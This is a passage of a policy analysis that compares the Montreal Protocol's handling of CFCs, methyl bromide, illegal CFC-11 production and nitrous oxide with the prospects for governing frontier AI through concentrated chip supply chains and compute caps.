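Staying out is always better by 4, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each would get 5 if all ten joined.

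Now add a trade ban between members and non-members, which costs a country 1 for each partner it loses. If the tenth country joins, it loses trade with the 9 − *k* countries still outside. If it stays out, it loses trade with the *k* members:

joining: (*k* + 1) − 5 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 13

staying out: *k* − *k* = 0

| Others that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
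|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

With the trade ban, a country is better off joining once seven others have joined. There are now two stable outcomes, in which either no country joins or all do. When all have joined, the ban restricts no trade because no country is left to exclude.

The ban makes things worse for a country that joins too early. In the game, the first to join would get −13 instead of −4. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk because it would bind nobody until at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. If the game's treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified, a country that ratifies third loses nothing while it waits. If five more follow, each member gets at least 1, while those outside get 0, so the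 third country has little reason to hold back.

The treaty could not take effect until its members accounted for two thirds of consumption, which also meant that outsiders would lose access to a large market from the start. In August 1988 only the United States and Mexico had ratified it, and Ogden thought it might not take effect on time. Enough countries had joined by the end of the year, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989.

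A trade ban also has to be believable, which is difficult because it hurts the countries that impose it. If only two of the game's ten countries were members, each would lose trade with eight others, and they might well drop the ban. With nine members, each would lose only one partner. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions to address climate change may lack both credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal measures were easier to believe because they began with a few chemicals and a limited list of goods.

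The 1987 text was much weaker at making countries keep their promises than at getting them to join. Ogden points out that companies might exaggerate their 1986 output to gain a larger allowance, yet the treaty set no penalty for false figures. Ogden proposed extending the trade sanctions to governments that misreported or let their industries do so.

### A ten-year delay

The game treats all countries as alike, but China and India differed from the others. A country with a large home market loses less when others refuse to trade with it, and one where few people yet own refrigerators may give up more by limiting CFCs. Suppose the tenth country loses only 0.5 for each country that refuses to trade with it, but gives up 8 by joining. If the other nine have joined, it gets 10 − 8 = 2 by joining and 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 by staying out, so the trade ban is no longer enough to make it join.

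The other nine members could still bring the tenth country in, either by lowering its cost of joining or by paying that cost. In this example, a payment of just over 2.5 would be enough. The nine could easily afford it, since each would gain 1 from the tenth country's cuts and 1 from restored trade, for a combined gain of 18. In reality, governments both lowered the cost and paid.

The Protocol made joining more attractive to developing countries by giving those that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head a ten-year delay. With about 1.1 billion people, China could have used up to 330,000 weighted tonnes a year under this limit, more than American factories made in 1986. Seidel and colleagues show that production moved to developing countries during the delay as it fell in rich ones. The delay therefore also gave developing countries time to build an industry that they would later have to close.

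### Paying for the change

In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of meeting the limits, meaning the extra costs that arise only because of the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment but would have spent $400,000 on replacements anyway, the incremental cost is $600,000. A committee of fourteen, half from developing countries and half from the rest, decides which costs qualify.

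Sunstein puts the Fund's initial resources at $400 million. China and India joined the treaty after the Fund was created. The Fund paid for changes in factories that used CFCs and for closing the plants that made them. According to Seidel and colleagues, it approved $275 million to end CFC production in five developing countries by 2010. This included $150 million for China, approved in 1999, and $82 million for India, approved in 2000.

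The payments compensated owners for closing plants early. The committee set the amounts by looking at how much of its capacity a plant had used, whether companies from rich countries owned part of it, and whether the owner could use the equipment to make something else. Governments could spend the money as they chose, as long as production ended on time. China put $17 million towards a plant that could make 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year, using the company's own patents.

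India had more trouble getting the technology. Several of its producers tried to license a multinational company's process for making HFCs. They could pay what Seidel and colleagues call an extremely high fee, accept a minority stake in a joint venture, or agree to limits on exports. They rejected all three, though one Indian company eventually made HFC-134a. Compensation for closing old plants did not guarantee access to the new technology on acceptable terms.

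Paying producers to stop can also lead to demands for a second payment. The agreement with India allowed plants to switch from CFCs to HCFCs, but barred further money for closing them later. When members brought forward the end of HCFCs in 2007, they told the committee to change its rules on paying for second conversions. By 2015 the committee had not agreed on guidelines for HCFC plants, but it had approved $385 million to end HCFC production in China, more than it had approved for all five countries' CFC plants. The closures also did not end CFC production permanently, since CFC-11 was later produced illegally.

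Even so, the CFC closures were cheap. The $275 million was less than 2% of what EPA had expected the 1987 limits to cost the United States alone.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler doubt that the treaty caused the early cuts in CFC emissions. In a 1997 article that Sunstein cites, they point out that many countries reduced emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. They argue that these governments were doing what already suited them. If so, the treaty is weaker evidence that governments can agree to limit something they would rather keep.

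EPA's figures make this plausible for the United States, where production fell well before the treaty required it and the early cuts were also the cheapest.

But the treaty may still have prompted cuts made before its deadlines. Sunstein accepts that countries cut early, but thinks it unclear how many of those cuts would have happened without the treaty. The negotiations spread information about the danger and the alternatives, and companies that expected limits had reason to prepare for them. By 1990 American producers were planning for a complete phase-out. Their early cuts could reflect national self-interest, the treaty or both.

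Murdoch and Sandler's evidence also has little bearing on the countries that joined later. A government that gained from cutting CFCs even when acting alone needed neither a trade threat nor a payment. China and India did not think cuts were worth making alone, and their CFC use was growing. Barrett's argument is more helpful here because it explains why such countries might join anyway. Dugoua notes that the economist Ulrich Wagner went further in 2016, crediting the trade measures with the treaty's almost universal membership.

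This claim is hard to test, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. The first import ban and the agreement to create the Fund also came in the same year, so the growth in membership after 1990 could be due to either. The best clue comes from 1989, when the trade rules were already in the treaty but governments had not yet agreed on the Fund. McDonald reports that Turkey had said it was willing to join that February and that Malaysia's environment department was recommending it. Only two months after the Montreal meeting, Taiwan had removed eight CFCs from a list of chemicals it encouraged its companies to make. China and India waited for the money. Turkey, Malaysia and Taiwan may also have been hoping for aid, but their behaviour fits the view that the trade rules were enough for smaller economies that depended on exports.

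## Four cases that separate producer concentration from substitutes

CFCs had both few producers and available substitutes, so their phase-out cannot show how much each advantage mattered. Other ozone-destroying gases had only one of these advantages, or neither. Comparing the gases keeps some things constant, since most fell under the same treaty and governments took advice on them from the same panels.

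| | Users could obtain substitutes | Main users had no good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | CFCs, 1987–96: rich countries almost ended production by the deadline | Methyl bromide: some American growers went on using it for 12 years after the deadline |
| Many producers | CFC-11 in foam after 2010: illegal production raised emissions for several years | Nitrous oxide: the treaty sets no limit |

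CFCs belong in the first cell because large plants in a few rich countries made nearly all of them, and users could replace or conserve much of what they bought, in some cases with technology from the 1970s (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*).

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers put into the soil before planting. It kills insects, weeds, rodents, plant diseases and nematodes (tiny worms, some of which attack roots), according to an EPA rule in the Federal Register (2015). Food companies also use it to fumigate stored goods. Governments added it to the Montreal Protocol at Copenhagen in 1992.

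In the 1990s, Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States and the Dead Sea Bromine Group in Israel made roughly 75% of the world's supply. CorpWatch's *Great Lakes Chemical Corporation*, a campaign group's profile, gives this figure and quotes a trade paper calling the bromine industry "an oligopoly". The industry was probably more concentrated than the CFC industry had ever been. EPA divided the American allowance for 2016 among four companies in proportion to their past business. Great Lakes got 61%, Albemarle 25%, the American arm of the Israeli producer 14%, and TriCal less than 1%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 4,500, compared with 2,958 for CFCs in 1986.

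Growers had substitutes for methyl bromide, but for some crops and places they were worse, more expensive or restricted. Methyl bromide was cheap and killed almost everything, so replacing it might take several other methods. A commenter on EPA's rule for 2016 listed what European farmers used instead, including other fumigants, heat treatment, crop rotation and resistant varieties. EPA replied that California strawberry growers still needed time to switch to chloropicrin, another fumigant. Some of those growers could not use another alternative, 1,3-dichloropropene, because of local limits on it.

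The treaty's deadline for methyl bromide moved several times. Governments began with a freeze in rich countries at the 1991 level. In 1995 they agreed to end production there by 2010, and in 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries. The US clean air law had originally set an earlier deadline of 2001. In October 1998 Congress relaxed that law, forbidding the EPA to end production before 2005 and allowing it to exempt some uses after that.

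The treaty also allowed these critical-use exemptions, which let companies keep making or importing a banned chemical for particular users. A government had to show that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Strawberry growers could qualify under this test, but they would have been unlikely to qualify under the stricter one for CFCs, which required a use to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society.

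Each exemption took a long time to arrange. For the 2016 exemption, EPA invited applications in May 2013 and reviewed them with the Department of Agriculture. The State Department sent the American request to UNEP in January 2014. An expert committee then questioned the request, and the treaty's members decided by consensus that November what to permit.

The American requests below come from EPA's *2006 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* and the agency's matching notices for 2007 through 2010. The tonnages are calculated from the 1991 level of 25,528 tonnes.

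| Year of use | US request, share of 1991 level | Tonnes | Crops or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37% | 9,445 | 17 |
| 2007 | 29% | 7,403 | 15 |
| 2008 | 25% | 6,382 | 15 |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 4,978 | 15 |
| 2010 | 15.7% | 4,008 | 15 |

Governments approved less than the United States requested. For 2006 they permitted it 6,898 tonnes of new production and imports, or 27% of the 1991 level, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). It had requested 37%, but growers could also draw on old stocks, so the gap overstates how much the members refused. The United States still received 59% of the total for the thirteen countries on that list. Some other amounts were tiny. Belgium got 180 kilograms for chicory in 2005, according to UNEP's *Annex II*, and UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) records 37 kilograms for British herbs and spices.

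Tomatoes and strawberries were in every American request from 2006 to 2010. Around 2000, tomatoes accounted for 30% of the methyl bromide that American growers put into soil, and strawberries for 19%. By the time EPA prepared its request for 2016, it had concluded that tomato growers in Michigan and Florida, and strawberry growers in Florida, had feasible alternatives, so it left them out even though they had applied. Only dry-cured ham and California strawberries remained. For 2017 the United States requested no methyl bromide for crops, although ham producers could keep using leftover gas.

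Methyl bromide's critical uses ended, or very nearly did. For 2016, the members permitted the United States less than 1% of its 1991 level. But this took 24 years from the Copenhagen meeting, whereas rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs within nine years of the Montreal meeting. Fumigation of goods for quarantine and before shipment was never part of the phase-out and has no end date.

The small number of producers made the limits easy to enforce. EPA knew that companies had made or imported 442,200 kilograms for critical uses in 2014 and sold 355,857 of them. It subtracted the unsold 86,343 kilograms and another 7,906 for old stocks from the next allowance it set, then divided the remaining 140,531 kilograms among the four companies. Even with so few producers, governments did not set the limit at zero while growers could argue that they had no equally good substitute.

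Another explanation is that the growers and producers were good at lobbying. Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, attributes the delay to people being allowed to put profit and politics ahead of precaution. Great Lakes belonged to at least three industry groups set up around methyl bromide. About 80% of American soil use of the chemical was in California and Florida, which gave two large states a strong interest in defending it. Great Lakes also had revenue of $2.4 billion in 1995, less than a tenth of DuPont's in 1987, so losing a product of a given size would have hurt it more than DuPont.

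Lobbying and the lack of substitutes are hard to separate here. A chemical company with a profitable replacement to sell has less reason to defend the old product, and a grower with a cheap alternative has less reason to write to Congress. The exemption rules also gave companies and growers an incentive to argue that alternatives did not work. But the amounts requested fell every year, and EPA attributed much of the fall to new alternatives reaching the market. If lobbying alone had driven the requests, they would probably have fallen less.

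### CFC-11 after the ban

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production of it after 2006, and the treaty required all of them to stop by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking CFC-11 for decades, but the leak should have shrunk as less of the gas remained in the foam.

Scientists can estimate emissions of such a gas without visiting a factory, because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it:

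emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

In 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. If the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, the stratosphere destroys 230 ÷ 57.5 = 4 parts per trillion a year. The concentration was falling by only about 1 part per trillion a year, so emissions must have been adding about 3.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, applied a more detailed version of this calculation to two decades of measurements from remote sites. CFC-11 emissions were steady at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, but averaged 67,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

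A slower decline could also mean that the stratosphere had been destroying less CFC-11, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50% after 2012, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more HCFC-22 and other industrial gases, and this air had mostly come from eastern Asia. Using atmospheric models, the team confirmed that emissions had risen, but found that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

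This evidence didn't prove that anyone was making CFC-11. The gas could have come from demolished buildings. But to explain the emissions, the bank would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. And if demolition were the cause, American emissions should have risen early, but they fell from 2008 to 2014. Factories can also make small amounts of CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, though Montzka and colleagues expected factories to capture most of it. They concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

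A year later Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to find the source. When the wind brings polluted air to a station, a computer model can trace where that air has been, and combining many such episodes shows which regions are emitting. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, this was about 40 to 60% of the global rise, and the team found no clear increase in any other eastern Asian country. Measurements from the two stations could not show where the rest of the rise came from.

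Air measurements could not show who had used the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had investigated this on the ground in 2018. Its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes widespread illegal use by foam makers, most of them in the region that Rigby's team identified.

CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, less than before the rise and some 10,000 below its 2014–17 level. Emissions of two related gases, carbon tetrachloride (from which manufacturers make CFC-11) and CFC-12, had also risen, then fallen one or two years before those of CFC-11. That sequence is consistent with factories in the region making CFC-11 until 2017 or 2018. They may have left as much as 112,000 tonnes of it in foam and other products, which will leak out slowly, but scientists think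 the world has avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

How serious the episode was depends on the measure. The industry association EFCTC estimated that the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not have much effect on recovery. Montzka's team calculated that the emissions had slowed the yearly decline in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both can be true, because the first compares the emissions with all the chlorine already there and the second compares them with how fast chlorine was declining.

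Counting this case among those with many producers needs some defence, because the evidence shows many scattered foam makers but not how many plants supplied them. A handful of illegal plants could have made all the extra CFC-11. But the authorities clearly no longer had a short list of known producers to check. The Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its CFC plants, and anyone with the raw materials and fairly simple equipment could start production again. The foam makers had substitutes, including HCFCs and hydrocarbons, but presumably found CFC-11 cheaper or easier to use. Substitutes had helped governments agree on a ban, but they did not make every factory obey it. More than five years passed between the start of the rise and the first published evidence, and even then the uncertainty in the global estimate was over 35 times the American allowance of methyl bromide for 2016.

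### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide had neither advantage. Most human-caused emissions come from farming, where soil microbes turn some of the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure into the gas. Farmers don't buy the gas from a company, so governments have no producer to license. Farmers can waste less fertiliser, but crops need nitrogen, and nothing replaces it.

A small part of the problem would be much easier to control. Factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, also release nitrous oxide, but they are few, and their owners can install equipment that destroys the gas.

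The chemist Paul Crutzen warned in 1970–71 that nitrous oxide from fertilisers and fuel might deplete ozone, about three years before Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs. Andersen and colleagues' list of every group of chemicals that governments added to the treaty between 1987 and 2016 does not include nitrous oxide. Its absence fits the idea that a gas with many sources and no substitute is the hardest to control. But soils and oceans also release nitrous oxide naturally, and governments have treated it mainly as a climate problem, so the absence may have other causes.

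### Halons as a check

Rich countries stopped making halons, the fire-extinguisher chemicals, in 1994, two years before their deadline for CFCs. Going by the table, one would expect years of exemptions for new production, because halons seemed similar to methyl bromide. DuPont and Great Lakes dominated the American market, and some users, such as aircraft operators, had no proven replacement.

The main reason is that users could rely on the existing bank of halon. Methyl bromide escapes when a farmer treats a field, whereas halon stays in a cylinder until there is a fire, and most cylinders are never discharged. Andersen and colleagues report that testing and training caused 90% of halon emissions, and fire-safety experts found ways to stop both. Electronics experts on the treaty's solvents committee documented that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. Recyclers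 could clean halon from owners who no longer needed it and pass it on to those who did.

Suppose a bank of 100 tonnes loses 10 tonnes a year, 9 of them in tests and training, so it will last 10 years. If the tests and training stop, it loses 1 tonne a year and lasts 100 years. A government can then end production without leaving aircraft unprotected, and engineers have decades to find a replacement.

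Methyl bromide also had a bank, but it was small. American companies held 158 tonnes of old stock at the end of 2014, after selling 198 tonnes that year, and nobody could recover the gas from a treated field. Great Lakes sold both methyl bromide and halons, so the number and identity of the producers cannot explain why halon production ended so much sooner. The halon case suggests that what matters is whether users can keep getting the service they need, which a large enough bank can provide for a while even without a substitute.

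### How much four cases can prove

On the simplest reading, substitutes affect how strict a limit governments will accept, and concentration affects whether they can enforce it. The limit on methyl bromide was easy to enforce, but governments were slow to tighten it. Some factories broke the complete ban on CFC-11. CFCs in rich countries had both substitutes and concentrated production, while nitrous oxide had no limit.

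The pattern is plausible, but four cases can't establish it. Suppose a statistician tried to explain how far each phase-out got, scoring each advantage as 1 if a gas had it and 0 if not:

progress = *a* + *b* × (few producers) + *c* × (substitutes) + *d* × (both together)

This equation has four unknowns and there are only four cases, so some set of values will fit any four outcomes perfectly, including the opposite of the real ones. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right.

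The gases also differ in ways the table leaves out. Methyl bromide helped grow food, and its main users were organised and concentrated in two states, while many CFCs went into hairspray and deodorant. Some of the cases are not independent, because the success of the earlier phase-out made possible the ban that illegal CFC-11 producers broke. Whether a chemical has a good substitute can also change. The limits on methyl bromide pushed growers to find alternatives, so by 2016 most American tomato growers were arguably in the same position as CFC users had been.

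Frontier AI has few producers. If it also has no adequate substitute, it belongs to the same case as methyl bromide. That would be a discouraging precedent for a quick ban, but a better one for limits that tighten gradually and allow exemptions. Governments cut methyl bromide's critical uses by more than 99%, but this took over two decades, and throughout that time they could still find the companies that made it.

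## Where AI production is concentrated and what could be controlled

A CFC plant turned raw materials directly into the gas that destroyed ozone, so a government could limit the harm by limiting the plant's output. No company in AI has quite that position. One firm builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, another uses them to make the chips, and others design the chips, house them in data centres or train models on them. Most of these stages are highly concentrated, but the companies a government could most easily regulate do not make the models.

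### From lithography machines to models

| Stage | Leaders and their share | What a regulator could count |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | Machines delivered, and the factories that hold them |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue (second quarter of 2026) | Silicon wafers processed, chips finished |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all of it together | Memory units shipped |
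| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing capacity | Chips sold, and their buyers |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of capacity together (end of 2025) | Chips installed, electricity used |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, under 25% of working capacity together (end of 2025) | Large training runs, where someone reports them |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet light, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet light, but much less efficiently.

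The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other firms design. Its market share, like that of CFC producers, depends on what one counts. The figure used here comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), a market research report that also counts chips for phones and PCs. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips alone is probably higher. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a share of only 44% for 2026 because IDC defines the industry more broadly.

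Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists TrendForce's market shares for the ten largest contract chipmakers. Those shares give a Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, of about 5,350, compared with 2,958 for the American CFC market in 1986 and about 4,500 for the American methyl bromide allowances.

The table's figure for Nvidia's share comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and covers all the major designers, including Google and Amazon. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave a higher figure, above 90%, for the narrower market of graphics processors in data centres. Epoch AI also found that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself. A rule for Nvidia's customers would miss much of that capacity.

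The share of the five data-centre owners is rising. It was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The last row of the table is the least certain. It rests on one researcher's best guess, published by Epoch AI, that the three developers together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million "H100-equivalents" in operation. This unit expresses every AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The row omits Meta and Google DeepMind, which may have used slightly under half of Google's chips.

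DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have far more than that at their own stage of the supply chain, while the three developers together have about as large a share of computing as DuPont had of CFCs. The large shares are also harder for competitors to take. CFCs were fairly simple to make, and 22 countries had plants, but nobody could soon replace TSMC or ASML. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip industry with nuclear technology. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

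The number of governments that would have to agree is also small. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The United States and the EEC together accounted for 81% of reported CFC output in 1986. By Miailhe's figures, the United States alone would pass the two-thirds threshold for the Montreal Protocol to take effect, although that treaty also needed eleven ratifications.

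Model developers are the counterpart of the CFC producers in what they sell, but the firms a government could find and limit as easily are TSMC and Nvidia. Controlling AI through these two would be like controlling CFC-11 through its raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Sastry and colleagues mention one precedent for this approach, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

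### Why a government might count chips

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest early account of governing AI through its hardware, usually called compute governance. They start by observing that the most capable models have generally needed the most compute. The compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010. They then compare compute with the other resources needed to build a model, and with the finished model.

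| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

*Detectable* means that others can notice it. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), on chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It needs

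10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Nvidia's H100 servers hold eight chips and draw 10.2 kilowatts, so this cluster would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is as much power as tens of thousands of American homes use. An owner could hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site, but that would be expensive.

Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. The holder can unplug a chip, and while one customer is using it nobody else can. A published algorithm, by contrast, is available to anyone who can read it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Chips are also *quantifiable*, because regulators can easily count them and rate them by speed. The fourth property, concentrated supply, strengthens the other three, because a government can start counting from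 a short list of makers and sellers.

A government that could count chips would know who could train frontier models, and could steer computing power towards safer projects and withhold it from companies that broke the rules.

Sastry and colleagues also argue against relying on regulating the use of models, because running a single copy takes so little compute that it is very hard to find every computer running one. Thieves might also steal a model that its developer had kept private. McDonald gave much the same reason for the ozone treaty's controls on production, so the parallel with CFCs is good up to this point.

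### A chip does no fixed amount of harm

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries could add up different CFCs because a tonne, weighted by how much ozone it could destroy, did about the same damage whoever released it. Compute can't be weighted by harm in this way, because the same chip can help train a dangerous model or translate letters.

Most AI computing serves people who are using finished models. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 90% from Amazon's cloud business and 80–90% from Nvidia. These estimates are several years old, but a general cap on chips would still fall heavily on ordinary users. Ambler argued that a cap on CFCs would raise the price until customers gave up the uses they valued least. That was acceptable because those uses did as much damage as the rest. A cap on chips might leave the wrong projects running, since a company racing to build the most powerful model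 could outbid a hospital.

A government would therefore want to limit particular uses, such as very large training runs, which requires knowing what the chips are doing. The ozone treaty's negotiators avoided this monitoring by not regulating users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic.

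High accuracy at detecting training runs is less impressive when those runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and a detection program is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 95 training runs but also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five in six of its alarms are false. No one has systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise their work.

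Small violations were also less serious with CFCs, since a few factories that cheated would deplete the ozone layer only a little more. With AI, a small violation might do disproportionate harm. The 29,000 chips in the example are about 0.15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. A treaty that tracked 99.8% of the world's chips could still miss a run of that size.

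### Installed chips and copied models

Each new refrigerator or aerosol can needed newly made CFCs, so a limit on production soon affected customers, though it did not affect the bank of gas already in equipment. AI chips already in use form a similar bank. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact number is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running.

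Because the industry is growing so fast, a limit on new chips would bite slowly in one sense and quickly in another. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the world has 100 units today, it had about 30 a year ago and has added 70. Now suppose governments halve production:

without a limit: 100 × 3.3 = 330 units next year

with production halved: 100 + 35 = 135 units next year

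The limit leaves next year's capacity nearly 60% lower than it would otherwise be, but still about a third higher than this year's. The 50% cut in the 1987 treaty had the same weakness. However, chips already installed are easier to deal with than old insulating foam, because most are in large buildings with known owners, and a government could order those owners to switch the chips off.

Nothing like that is possible once a developer has published an open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Copying it costs almost nothing and requires no factory, so governments could not limit the number of copies by restricting production, as they could with CFC-11.

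The effect of limiting the leading developers therefore depends partly on how far behind the open models are. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a gap of about three months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says the gap on the same index has ranged from roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and stresses that the choice of tests makes a large difference. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months.

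Even a model that trails the frontier can do harm. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

These lags arose while the closed developers kept advancing and the open ones kept following, sometimes by learning from the leaders' models, so they don't prove that any limit would be worthless within months. If governments stopped both groups, the open models already in circulation would remain, but better ones might not appear. If they stopped only the American companies, Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai could catch up in less than a year.

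### The same limit permits more each year

A kilogram of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone as it did in 1987. An operation on a chip, by contrast, achieves more every year, because researchers find better ways to train models. Suppose the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. A cap on training runs then allows, in terms of what the same work took when the cap began,

cap × 3ᵗ after *t* years

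A cap of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which an American executive order of 2023 required developers to report (a later order revoked it in January 2025), would after two years permit what had once taken

10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶ operations

The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range makes a large difference to a cap:

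| Halving time | Gain per year | What a cap of 10²⁶ allows after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28 × 10²⁶ |

Individual models can differ by much more. In the data behind the May figures, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and scores 147 on the index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released six months later, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 86 times fewer. A cap of 10²⁶ would have forbidden Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5. One pair of models is a poor measure of progress, and Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. OpenAI's GPT-5, at an equally speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵, scored higher than either in August 2025, so xAI may have used compute inefficiently. But these differences also suggest that the number of operations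 is a rough guide to what a model can do.

Developers can widen the gap on purpose. Ansari lists several ways around a threshold, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer can improve an existing model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.
- **Distillation.** It can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold.
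- **Longer thinking.** It can let a model do more computing each time it answers, which no limit on training covers.

To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size needs about 3,200 chips and 4 megawatts, so many more organisations could afford one and inspectors would be far less likely to notice it. The ozone treaty's members also tightened their limits repeatedly, but each time they reduced CFCs further. Governments that capped training would have to keep tightening just to hold the same abilities back, and each cut would restrict more harmless work.

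Control over chips is still useful. Better methods also help the companies with the most chips, so those companies can stay ahead. Limits on chips could shape who leads for a long time, even if they keep any particular AI ability scarce for only a few years.

### How long the concentration could last

Concentration in chip manufacturing is still increasing. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, and has risen since. Intel and Samsung remain competitive, however. Both had products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

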